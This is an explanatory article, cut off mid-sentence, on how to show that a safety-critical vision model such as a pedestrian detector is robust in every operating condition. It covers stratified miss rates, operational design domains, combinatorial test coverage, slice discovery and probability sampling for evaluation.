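# Showing that a safety-critical vision model is robust across operating conditions

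## What has to be shown, and how an average can hide a failure

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a description of what is in it. Nearly all vision models are now neural networks trained on labelled images. Cars use them to find pedestrians, and pathology laboratories use them to find tumours in scanned tissue. A presentation published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, lists visual landing and the detection of runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle straying onto a runway) among their uses in aviation. A model used for tasks like these is safety-critical because a wrong output can hurt someone.

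Developers usually summarise such a model with one score over a large set of test images. But light, weather and cameras vary, and a model that does well on a clear day can do very badly in other conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five models only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The detection score fell by up to 62.9% at night. Darkness may not explain the whole drop, since the night images came from a different dataset, with different cameras and streets. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested models that search drone footage for missing people. The models found nearly nine in ten people in one daylight dataset, but only 2 of 759 in a set of 300 real night images.

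### Detection and its two errors

A detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user picks a confidence threshold and discards every box that scores below it. Evaluators then compare the remaining boxes with reference labels, which are boxes that people have drawn. They measure overlap with intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. By common convention, a value of 0.5 or more counts as a match, and each reference box can match only one detected box.

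Matching produces true positives (TP, real objects found), false positives (FP, false alarms) and false negatives (FN, misses). The standard measures follow from these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the fraction of real objects that the model finds.
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the fraction of the model's boxes that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single number that is high only when both are.

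Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ran the smallest version of YOLOv8, a common detector, on 200 downscaled driving frames in which annotators had marked 1,892 pedestrians. The detector found 100, missed 1,792 and raised 58 false alarms. Recall was only 5.3% and F1 just under 10%, despite a tolerable-sounding precision of 63.3%.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate means little unless the threshold is reported with it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on clear images and used it for every other condition. A search crew has to choose a threshold before the flight, so retuning it for each kind of haze would have measured a best case that no crew could achieve in practice. Many papers instead report mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision over the whole range of thresholds and averages it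 over object classes. mAP is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show how a model performs at the single threshold a car uses.

Misses and false alarms do not always rise together. In manual checks of 300 frames for *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for robots that move among people, recall fell at night while precision stayed high. Misses are also harder to notice. As Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, an operator can see a misplaced box, but a frame in which the detector has missed everyone looks just like an empty one. False alarms matter too, because they can make a car brake for no reason, so a sensible requirement limits both errors. The examples below focus on the miss rate.

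### The claim, and the conditions it covers

No model works everywhere, so engineers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain (ODD), the full set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The US road safety agency's definition, quoted in the French transport ministry's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (DGITM, 2022), covers where a system may drive, such as road types and speeds, and when, such as by day or night and in what weather. Aviation has a close equivalent, the "declared operational domain". The EU's aviation safety agency wants evidence that an AI system works safely within this domain, and suggests that authorities ask whether the validation covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones (EASA, 2026).

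A camera's domain divides naturally by light, weather and sensor. Combining these gives operating conditions, or strata, such as "night, unlit road, dry". Strata do not overlap, and together they cover the domain, so every encounter with a pedestrian belongs to exactly one. Hüger uses "slices", which can overlap, since one frame may show both a crowd and occlusion. The overlap does no harm when the aim is to find failures, but it means that the slices do not add up to the overall score. The sensor is included because different devices record the same scene differently. In medicine, *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) calls for separate evaluation on relevant subsets of images, and names scanning equipment as one way to form them.

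Robustness means meeting a stated performance requirement in every condition of the operational design domain, not only on average. For a pedestrian detector, the claim to be shown is that Eₕ ≤ rₕ for every stratum h of the domain, where Eₕ is the fraction of pedestrians missed in that stratum and rₕ is the most the requirement allows there. The claim covers one version of the model, with one threshold, one camera and one domain, so changing the camera, for example, makes it a new claim.

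Regulators have so far not set a value for rₕ. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe their system's operating domain, including weather and lighting, but set no quantitative performance requirement, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Someone still has to set the number, probably separately for each condition, since a competent human also sees less against a low sun.

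A maker can make a model appear robust by narrowing its domain. DGITM notes that a domain can be derived from what the system is able to do. Taken far enough, this makes robustness true by definition, because a maker who finds that the model fails in glare can declare glare outside the domain. This exclusion seems legitimate only if the vehicle can recognise glare when it meets it and respond safely. DGITM does ask that the terms describing a domain be measurable and observable by the system, but it also notes that some approaches leave out visibility, which is a problem for any system that relies on a camera. These gaps matter most when no human is supervising. Under the UN's driver-assistance regulation, published on EUR-Lex, an automated driving system must manage every situation reasonably expected within its domain without the driver, whereas an assistance system may fail to recognise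 some environmental conditions because the driver remains in control.

"Every condition" here means conditions that arise by themselves. A separate and larger literature studies adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, separate the two because adversarial images typically do not resemble what a camera sees in bad weather or bad light. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, one paragraph covers errors and faults that arise in a system or its environment, and the next covers attempts by third parties to exploit its weaknesses. One can estimate how often fog occurs, but an attacker chooses the input, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next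 attack. Good results on either kind of image are therefore no evidence of robustness to the other.

### What an overall score leaves open

Let Wₕ be the share of all cases that fall in stratum h, and Aₕ the model's accuracy there. The aggregate accuracy is

A = Σ Wₕ × Aₕ

that is, each stratum's accuracy times its share, added up. This is plain bookkeeping and holds for any model. Error rates obey the same rule, E = Σ Wₕ × Eₕ. For a miss rate the shares have to be shares of pedestrians encountered, which can differ a good deal from shares of hours driven or of frames recorded.

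Suppose a hypothetical car encounters 97% of its pedestrians by day, 2.5% on unlit roads at night and 0.5% in low-sun glare, and there are two models to choose from.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Model 1 miss rate | Added to Model 1's total | Model 2 miss rate | Added to Model 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 97% | 0.5% | 0.485% | 0.3% | 0.291% |
| Unlit night | 2.5% | 4% | 0.100% | 4% | 0.100% |
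| Low-sun glare | 0.5% | 40% | 0.200% | 60% | 0.300% |
| All | 100% | | 0.785% | | 0.691% |

Model 1's maker can truthfully advertise that it detects 99.2% of pedestrians, even though it misses two in five in glare. Model 2 misses three in five in glare but has a better overall score. Daytime cases are so much more common that its gain of 0.2 percentage points by day adds almost twice as much to the overall score as its loss of 20 points in glare takes away. A buyer who compares overall scores will therefore choose Model 2. A development team that tunes for the overall score will also come to favor models like Model 2, even if nobody on the team decided that glare doesn't matter.

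How much does an overall error rate guarantee about a single stratum? Every term in the sum is zero or more, so no term can exceed the total. For a stratum with share W and error rate Eₛ, this gives W × Eₛ ≤ E, and hence

Eₛ ≤ E / W.

Model 1's total of 0.785% gives a limit of 0.81% for daytime, which is informative, and 31.4% for unlit night. The limit for glare is 157%, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%. In general, an aggregate error of E puts no limit on the error in any stratum whose share is no larger than E. Further analysis of the total alone can't fix this, because a model that missed every pedestrian in glare and 0.286% of the others would also score 0.785%.

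The overall miss rate can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in glare only if it is no higher than 0.025%, or one miss in 4,000 pedestrians. That is about thirty times lower than Model 1's overall rate. Testing in glare directly is much easier, which is why test plans set aside a number of cases for each condition.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) treat a more general version of the problem. They fix a minimum share α and find the worst average loss over all subpopulations at least that large. This equals the average loss over the worst-performing α of cases, which is called conditional value at risk in finance. When encounters are grouped only by the three conditions, Model 1's miss rate is 40% over the worst 0.5% of encounters, 10% over the worst 3%, and 1.9% over the worst 20%. A worst-case measure can therefore still hide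 the glare failure if α is large, and 20% is one of the paper's example values. Li and colleagues also look for the smallest share at which the worst case is still acceptable, which they call a certificate of robustness. If a 5% miss rate is acceptable, that share is 6.3% for Model 1 and 8.3% for Model 2. Smaller is better, so this measure ranks the two models correctly. However, it can reveal a failure only if somebody recorded the relevant attribute, such as the angle of the sun in the case of glare.

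Some robustness measures are also averages that can hide a failure. Mahin and colleagues' Weather Robustness Index divides the average score over fog, rain, snow and night by the clear-weather score, so a good result in rain can offset a bad one at night, though they also publish the drop for each condition. Pettersen and Zhu increase the severity of simulated weather step by step until the model first fails on an image, then average that failure point over all the images. This average is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show whether a detector is safe in any particular condition.

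The mix of conditions in a test set also rarely matches the mix in use. Mahin and colleagues note that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets. Of the 1,000 frames that Hüger drew on, 2 were at night and 3 had glare, and a random draw of 200 contained no night frames. If a test set held equal numbers of pedestrians from the three conditions in the table, Model 1 would miss 14.8% and Model 2 21.4%. The overall error would be about twenty or thirty times higher and the ranking would reverse, even though the models had not changed. An aggregate score depends on the mix of conditions as well as the model, so it means little until the mix is known. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, which the larger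 subsets can mask in the overall figures.

### Why a rare condition can still matter

Glare deserves more than 0.5% of the attention even if it accounts for only 0.5% of encounters. The first reason is that a small percentage of encounters can still include many failures. Over a million encounters, Model 1 misses 2,000 pedestrians in glare and Model 2 misses 3,000.

The second is that the weighted average treats every miss as equally bad. Let cₕ be the average harm from one miss in stratum h. The expected harm per encounter is then Σ Wₕ × Eₕ × cₕ, which can rank models differently from the miss rate. Per million encounters, Model 2 has 1,940 fewer misses by day but 1,000 more in glare, so it is the worse model once a miss in glare does about twice the harm of a miss by day. That seems plausible, because a driver who might have intervened is looking into the same sun. These models are invented,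 and for real ones the ratio of harms would be hard to estimate.

Hüger's scheme for choosing test frames includes a harm term, which weights each condition by severity, exposure, difficulty of detection and the risk that people over-trust the system. Glare received a weight of 0.11, against 0.23 for pedestrians near or behind vehicles, partly because it appeared so rarely in the 1,000 frames. That reasoning looks shaky, because the weight should reflect how often glare occurs in use, while its frequency in a dataset depends on when and where the recording cars drove.

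The harm from a missed detection also varies within a stratum. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) argues that missing a person directly in front of the car is worse than missing one in a distant crowd. Yet the most common benchmark subset, which selects pedestrians by visibility and height in pixels, can leave out people right in front of the vehicle. The paper gives a braking distance of 22 metres at 30 km/h. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the paper's images, so it counts misses of clearly visible people at least that tall as a separate category.

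## Choosing the conditions to test and finding the missed ones

A claim that a model is robust in every condition is only as reliable as the list of conditions tested. If the list omits low-sun glare, a detector can pass every test and still miss two in five pedestrians in glare, as Model 1 does. Engineers need a systematic way to write the list, and then a way to find the conditions they missed.

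### Published taxonomies

For road vehicles, much of the work of listing conditions already exists in standards. An early one is BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), better known as PAS 1883, from Britain's national standards body. It splits the domain into scenery (roads, junctions and other things that stay put), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Each part branches further. Environmental conditions lead to weather, for example, and weather leads to rain, for which the document suggests numerical bands. Several of its attributes bear directly on a camera:

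| Attribute | How PAS 1883 (2020) divides it |
|---|---|
| Ambient light | Day: above 2,000 lux. Low ambient light: 1 to 2,000 lux. Night: below 1 lux |
| Sun | Height above the horizon; in front, behind, left or right |
| Rain | Light: below 2.5 mm/h. Moderate: 2.5 to 7.6. Heavy: 7.6 to 50. Violent: 50 to 100. Cloudburst: above 100 |
| Snow | Light: visibility above 1 km. Moderate: 0.5 to 1 km. Heavy: below 0.5 km |

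BSI withdrew this edition in March 2025. Its content had already contributed to an international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, which specifies a taxonomy and a format for describing a domain. The current PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to using the ISO standard. ISO's taxonomy still has the same three top-level branches, according to a summary by Shakeri (2024) of the German Aerospace Center.

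The 2020 bands are wide. "Low ambient light" covers both a street under ordinary lamps and a dull afternoon with perhaps a hundred times as much light. Rain rates are averages over some period and area, and BSI warns that rain at the vehicle can briefly be much heavier. To know which band a frame belongs to, a tester may therefore have to measure light and visibility at the camera.

A tree of attributes also shows little about how they combine. BSI gives the example of a system that may use motorways, but only when it isn't raining. A checklist with one line for motorways and another for rain can't express this, though a written definition can. Some attributes outside the weather branch also affect what a camera can see. DGITM points out that road users hide one another, so dense traffic can limit visibility. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that domains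 are too complex for tree-like descriptions and that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. A published taxonomy helps testers avoid missing obvious conditions, but following one doesn't show that the list is complete.

### Adding the state of the camera

BSI's taxonomy describes the vehicle's surroundings but has no entry for a scratched lens or a misaligned camera, even though the camera supplies the model's only input. T. Schwarz of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Dickmann (2026) in an interview that sensor capability and the operational design domain are coupled. Nuro has used several sets of sensors over the years and trains its models across them so that they learn the scene rather than the quirks of one sensor.

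Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a way to put the camera's condition on the list. They join an existing catalogue of thirty "noise factors", meaning things that degrade a camera's output, to situation coverage analysis, which divides a system's circumstances into a grid of distinct situations. The method works as follows:

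1. Experts select the factors that matter for the task, and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They drop factors that only slow the camera or make it lose frames.
2. They give each factor a few states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They also note which factors depend on each other.
3. They combine the states into grids and remove the combinations that make no sense.
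4. Each row of a grid becomes part of a requirement. One might read that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it under the conditions in row 1.

The paper's example has 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, usage, environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. The grids for these groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, 252 in all, which a test team could probably manage.

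However, the total stays small only because each grid combines factors from a single group. Low light belongs to the environment group and lens scratches to the usage group, so no row contains both. Yet a scratch that does no harm by day might scatter the light of oncoming headlamps at night. Combining all five grids in full would give about 80 million rows. Dependencies would not reduce that number much, because they shrink only the usage grid, from 144 rows to 108. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work. Their position paper uses illustrative expert judgements and does not test a model, so it is better support for listing camera faults than for this particular grid.

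### Too many combinations

Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations to test. Suppose a team chooses six factors (light, rain, fog, road surface, lens condition and the pedestrian's clothing) with four levels each. That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and a seventh factor with four levels would raise the total to 16,384. Some combinations can't occur, such as low-sun glare at midnight, but removing them may not reduce the total much. In one worked example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), constraints reduce 36 combinations to 34.

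Software testers have long had a partial answer, the covering array. *TestifAI* (2026) reports that researchers have also used covering arrays to choose test inputs for deep learning models. A t-way covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. Testers call the two-way case pairwise. Six factors with four levels each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so pairwise coverage requires 240 combinations. Each test sets all six factors and therefore covers 15 combinations, and about twenty well-chosen tests cover all 240. Three-way coverage requires 1,280 combinations, for which 64 tests are enough.

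A pairwise suite is guaranteed to trigger a failure only if one or two conditions always cause it. If a model always fails when fog meets a dirty lens, whatever the other four factors are, at least one test will trigger the failure. If the failure also requires the pedestrian to wear a dark coat, the suite may miss it, since twenty tests can contain at most 400 of the 1,280 three-way combinations. *TestifAI* notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. A detector can also pass a single test by luck, because in fog it misses some pedestrians and finds others, whereas a software bug usually appears every time its conditions are met.

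Measuring what a pairwise suite misses requires running every combination and checking which failures the smaller suite would have caught. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. It used 1,500 questions and combined five kinds of image degradation, such as blur, with five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. Two of the models were versions of Qwen, an open model family. Of the questions they answered correctly under each degradation alone, they got 29% and 26%, respectively, wrong under at least one combination. Pairwise suites of 25 tests found on average 53% and 57% of these affected questions, compared with 43% and 44% for random selection and 65% and 68% for starting with the strongest degradations. A test order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

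Testing only the strongest degradations would also have missed failures at milder ones. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed at some other combination of strengths. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a milder edit could change a different word in the question, and natural fog may behave more regularly. Still, a test plan that checks only the densest fog in the domain relies on thinner fog being easier, which is worth checking. Some later methods search for failing weather combinations instead of choosing all the tests in advance.

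### Covered and passed

Coverage records whether a condition was tested, while performance is whether the model met its requirement there (Eₕ ≤ rₕ). A developer could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage for a model that failed every test. Even if the model passes every test, a suite of twenty includes at most 20 of the 4,096 combinations, or about 0.5%, and one test per combination gives very little information about a miss rate.

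Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. *Closing the Gaps*, a post by Applied Intuition, which sells development software for automated vehicles, describes comparing labelled drive recordings and simulations with the definition of the domain. A dashboard then shows which combinations, such as urban intersections on rainy nights, have few or no cases.

Filling such a gap by driving can take a long time if the condition is rare, but the missing scene can also be generated. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) presents coverage as a way to validate Nuro's operational design domain, and shows a synthetic scene that a program generated from a written description to fill a gap. Nuro's job advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer* gives some idea of the work involved. The engineer helps to specify and break down a hierarchy of scenarios, and the company looks for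 experience with standards including ISO 34503 and with statistics, preferably Bayesian. Generating scenes makes sense when the alternative is having no test cases for a condition. But the generator may draw glare more cleanly than a real lens records it, so synthetic cases should have their own column in the coverage table until someone has compared the model's behaviour on synthetic and real scenes.

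Even careful selection from existing recordings can't cover conditions that those recordings don't contain. With Hüger's risk-guided selection, 98.5% of the chosen frames contained a missed pedestrian in one of the risk slices, compared with 34.0% of randomly chosen frames. But night and glare remained undercovered because the recordings included so little of either.

### Failures that nobody labelled

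A test set can also contain a condition that nobody recorded. If the model fails on the cases that share this condition, they form a hidden stratum. The best-known early evidence comes from medical imaging. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of exposing hidden strata in X-ray datasets.

One way to find missed conditions is to label the test images in more detail. A model for finding hip fractures had an almost perfect overall result and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The model detected only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second rests on about four missed fractures. Detailed labelling is slow, and it reveals only the groups the labeller thinks to label.

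Another method was to look through the model's errors for a pattern. A chest X-ray model detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.87. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Four in five of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. The model had apparently learned in part to recognise the drain, so it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

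The researchers also used an algorithm to search for missed conditions. For each disease, they used a standard method called k-means to group similar images, based on the numbers the network computes just before its final answer. They then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. In the pneumothorax data, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing them would probably have noticed the pattern. The method failed on a set of bone X-rays. Images with metal hardware were easy for the model to classify, but they made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

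Records are a poor guide to such groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the failures that matter in the clinic don't always match the data available to developers. Similarly, a driving log may give the time and the weather but is unlikely to note that the windscreen was greasy.

### Automatic slice discovery

Researchers have since turned the third approach into a family of tools for slice discovery, where a slice is a group of cases with something in common. Details vary, but most tools do roughly this:

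1. Run the model on labelled images that it didn't see in training, and record its errors.
2. Embed the images, which means turning each into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. The numbers can come from inside the tested model or from a separate one, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions.
3. Cluster the images, taking the errors into account, so that each cluster contains images that look alike and that the model gets wrong in a similar way.
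4. Describe each cluster. A person or a language model looks for what the images share, such as "pedestrians on wet, reflective roads".
5. Collect new images that fit the description, and check that the model really does worse on them.

A cluster chosen for its errors will always look bad on the images used to choose it, so it needs to be checked on other images. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on every image, and no condition is harder than any other. If someone splits 1,000 images at random into 50 groups of 20, there is a 55% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 20% or more. An algorithm that searches for bad groups will find them even more easily. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses one set of images to find slices and another to evaluate them. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers object detection, applies a different check, keeping a proposed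 slice only if errors become more likely as cases fit its description more closely.

The second step can miss errors caused by differences between cameras. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that don't affect the answer, including those between imaging devices. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the numbers used for clustering may therefore no longer contain the difference that explains the errors. If a hidden stratum consists of images from one faulty batch of lenses, the clusters may not show it.

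How often are the slices real? The usual test uses datasets in which researchers already know, or have deliberately created, a group on which the model does badly. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, ran five methods on four such datasets. One of the methods came from *HiBug2* (2025), which forms slices from combinations of descriptive tags. For each known group they found the best-matching slice, took its ten most typical images, and counted how many belonged to the group. These are the average fractions for an ordinary neural network:

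| Dataset and known failing groups | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on the "wrong" background | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CelebA: blond men, women in heavy makeup | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MNIST-Sum: certain pairs of digits | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

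The better tools put the right images at the top of a slice about half the time, and the weaker ones hardly ever do. The rest of a slice can be much worse. On Waterbirds, only 5% of the images in Domino's best-matching slices belonged to the known groups. Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00, but it doesn't work on an ordinary pedestrian detector because it needs a model that first predicts human-readable attributes, such as "dark wing", and then derives its answer from them.

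These results deserve some caution because the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals. The same applies to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, whose method also came first, in a benchmark with 886 settings. According to *HiBug2*, the field has no standard evaluation, and studies often build their own datasets.

More importantly, the table shows how well a tool recovers a group somebody already knew about. A safety team needs to know how many of the slices a tool reports are real failures, and the published benchmarks don't include that figure.

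Konforti and colleagues judged the slices that matched no known group only by looking at examples, because there was nothing to score them against. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) used a better test, in which people described each slice and the researchers then checked whether the model did worse on the group described. Most earlier human evaluations left out that check. For now, a discovered slice is best treated as a possible weakness that still needs checking. A search that finds no slices is only weak evidence that none exist, and no search can find a condition that is absent from the images.

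Developers already use such tools at scale. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* describes Meteor, a system that analyses millions of hours of driving data, proposes explanations for failures, retrieves similar scenes to validate them, and produces training examples. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but scenes used for training can't also serve as test cases, so the team needs new ones to show that it has fixed the failure.

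### Coarse or fine strata

A confirmed slice should become its own stratum, because coarse strata hide failures just as an overall average does. Suppose a detector is allowed to miss at most 5% of pedestrians at night. It misses 1% on lit roads, where 80% of night-time encounters happen, and 16% on unlit roads. Its overall night-time miss rate is 4%, so it passes, even though its miss rate on unlit roads is more than three times the limit.

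Strata can also be too fine, leaving too few test cases in each. If a team spreads 10,000 test pedestrians evenly over 4,096 combinations, each combination gets two or three. A detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in a combination with two test cases still has a 49% chance of detecting both. The number of cases each stratum needs depends on the requirement, but it is far more than two.

With a hierarchy, the team can keep most strata coarse and split one where there is a physical reason to expect a difference, such as the sun being in front of the camera rather than behind it, or where an audit has confirmed one. Not every slice needs its own stratum. *HiBug2* reports that correcting a model's errors on one slice also improved performance on overlapping slices, which suggests a shared cause. The team should define the strata before the final test, because afterwards it would be easy to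 merge a failing stratum with a passing neighbour.

Coarse strata reduce the amount of testing, but they don't narrow the range of conditions the claim covers. Under BSI's 2020 rules, anyone who defined a domain in general terms had to comply with all the sub-attributes, including those not named in the definition, so a maker who declared "rain" had also declared cloudbursts. Because strata must cover the whole domain, the list of strata also needs one for everything that fits nowhere else. If many real encounters fall into that stratum, the list is probably missing a condition.

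## Drawing a test sample that supports a claim about each condition

Once a team has listed its strata, it has to decide which encounters to test in each one. Most teams already own a large collection of images that costs little to use. But whether the results apply to cars on the road depends mainly on how the team picked the images, and less on how many it picked.

The most developed guidance on drawing such a sample comes from satellite mapping. In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) set out a protocol for checking maps of forest, cropland and other land cover. It is published by the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), a coordinating body of space agencies. Such maps usually come from a model that classifies images, so the statistical problem is much the same. Tyukavina and colleagues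 base every accuracy claim on a sample drawn by chance, and call a map without an accuracy assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis". They ask map-makers to reserve at least 30% of their budget for the assessment. They also warn that a map validated only for the whole globe may be less accurate in a particular region, just as a detector validated only across all conditions together may fail in glare.

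### Populations, frames and inclusion probabilities

The protocol's method is design-based inference. It makes no assumptions about how the model works or where its errors fall, because the only randomness it relies on is the randomness of the draw. Three terms define it:

- The population is everything the claim is about. For a pedestrian detector, that means every encounter with a pedestrian inside the operational design domain.
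- The sampling frame is the list or territory from which testers draw, such as the log of everything a fleet's cameras recorded in a year.
- The inclusion probability is the chance that a particular unit has of ending up in the sample.

In a probability sample, every unit in the population must have an inclusion probability above zero, and testers must know that probability for each unit they drew. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) gives these two conditions for maps. An encounter drawn with a probability of 1 in 50 stands for 50 encounters, so testers need the probability to know how many encounters each drawn one represents. The sample can't represent encounters that had no chance of selection.

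A sampling frame for a pedestrian detector is hard to build because nobody has a list of all the pedestrians in a year of video. The detector can't supply the list, because it would leave out everyone it missed and the measured miss rate would be zero. Map-makers face a similar problem when they want to sample real patches of forest, since listing every patch would mean mapping the whole region by hand. Tyukavina and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to draw random points and take the patches they land on. For video, testers can draw random moments and have people label every pedestrian in view. A random point is more likely to land on a large patch than a small one, and similarly, a pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds is ten times as likely to be sampled as one in view for one second. Testers can correct for this if they record how long each sampled pedestrian stays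 in view.

A convenient collection of images usually fails the first condition. In mapping, such collections typically contain sites beside roads and places that happen to have sharp aerial photographs. A test fleet's equivalents might be drives around the company's home city, or clips that an engineer saved because they looked interesting. Collecting more images of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose that in glare a model has a miss rate of 15% through a clean windscreen and 65% through a dirty one, and that each accounts for half of the encounters. The overall miss rate in glare is then 40%, but a fleet that washes its cars every morning would measure 15%, even over a million encounters.

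A team with such a collection can narrow its claim to the population the images represent, in this case cars with clean windscreens. It can also build a statistical model of how the collection differs from real use. Tyukavina and colleagues accept the second approach, called model-based inference, as statistically valid, but its conclusions are only as reliable as the model. They also accept conveniently collected data for training and as a supplement to a probability sample, though the supplement generally improves precision only slightly.

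A well-drawn sample can still develop gaps after it is drawn. Persistent cloud sometimes prevents map-makers from seeing what is on the ground at a sampled site, and Olofsson and colleagues then treat that site's inclusion probability as zero. Glare can cause the same problem in a camera test, because it can also hide a person from the people labelling the images. For example, a model might miss the person in 400 of 1,000 encounters with glare. Another sensor shows that somebody was there each time, but in 200 of the 400 misses the labellers can't make the person out. If the testers drop those 200 cases, they will report a miss rate of 200 in 800, or 25%. If they report them separately, readers can see that the true rate is between 20% and 40%.

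Under the protocol, testers should also publish how they randomised, the inclusion probabilities, the size of each stratum and every departure from the plan. Even discarding a clip because it was recorded close to another one changes the inclusion probabilities, sometimes in ways that nobody can work out. Testers may draw every thousandth clip from a random starting point, which often gives slightly better precision than a purely random draw, but the interval must not match a cycle in the errors. Such a match is rare on maps, but a test that took one clip every 24 hours would record every clip with the sun at about the same height.

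Random sampling from a driving log supports a claim about that log. Extending the claim to future use requires a separate argument that future use will resemble the log. For example, last year's log contains no encounters from a city where the company starts operating next year.

### Three ways to calculate the miss rate

The stratified estimator is the aggregate formula from earlier with measured miss rates in place of true ones. If testers draw nₕ encounters at random from stratum h and the model misses mₕ of them, then

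Ê = Σ Wₕ × êₕ, where êₕ = mₕ / nₕ.

Testers need to know each stratum's true share Wₕ and must sample at random within every stratum. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

SE(Ê) = √( Σ Wₕ² × êₕ(1 − êₕ) / (nₕ − 1) ).

The formula needs at least two cases in each stratum. It also assumes that the cases are drawn independently, and frames from a single drive are not independent.

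The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works without strata. Let zᵢ be 1 if the model misses pedestrian i and 0 if it doesn't, let πᵢ be that pedestrian's inclusion probability, and let N be the number of encounters in the frame. Then

Ê = (1/N) × Σ zᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sample. Each miss counts for as many encounters as it represents. Take a log of ten million encounters, 97% by day, 2.5% on unlit roads at night and 0.5% in low-sun glare, and draw 1,000 from each. With Model 1's true miss rates, testers would expect 5 misses by day, 40 at night and 400 in glare. A daytime encounter stands for 9,700 others like it, a night encounter for 250 and a glare encounter for 50. The total is 48,500 + 10,000 + 20,000 = 78,500 misses, or 0.785% of the log, which is Model 1's true overall rate. Simply dividing 445 misses by 3,000 cases would give 14.8%.

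The two estimators give the same answer when units are drawn at random within each stratum. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is more flexible because each unit can have its own inclusion probability, as when pedestrians stay in view for different lengths of time. If N is unknown, testers can estimate it by summing 1/πᵢ over the sampled pedestrians.

The difference estimator also uses the cases that nobody has labelled. It requires a prediction ẑᵢ, for every encounter in the frame, of how likely the model is to miss. The estimate is the average prediction plus a correction from the labelled sample:

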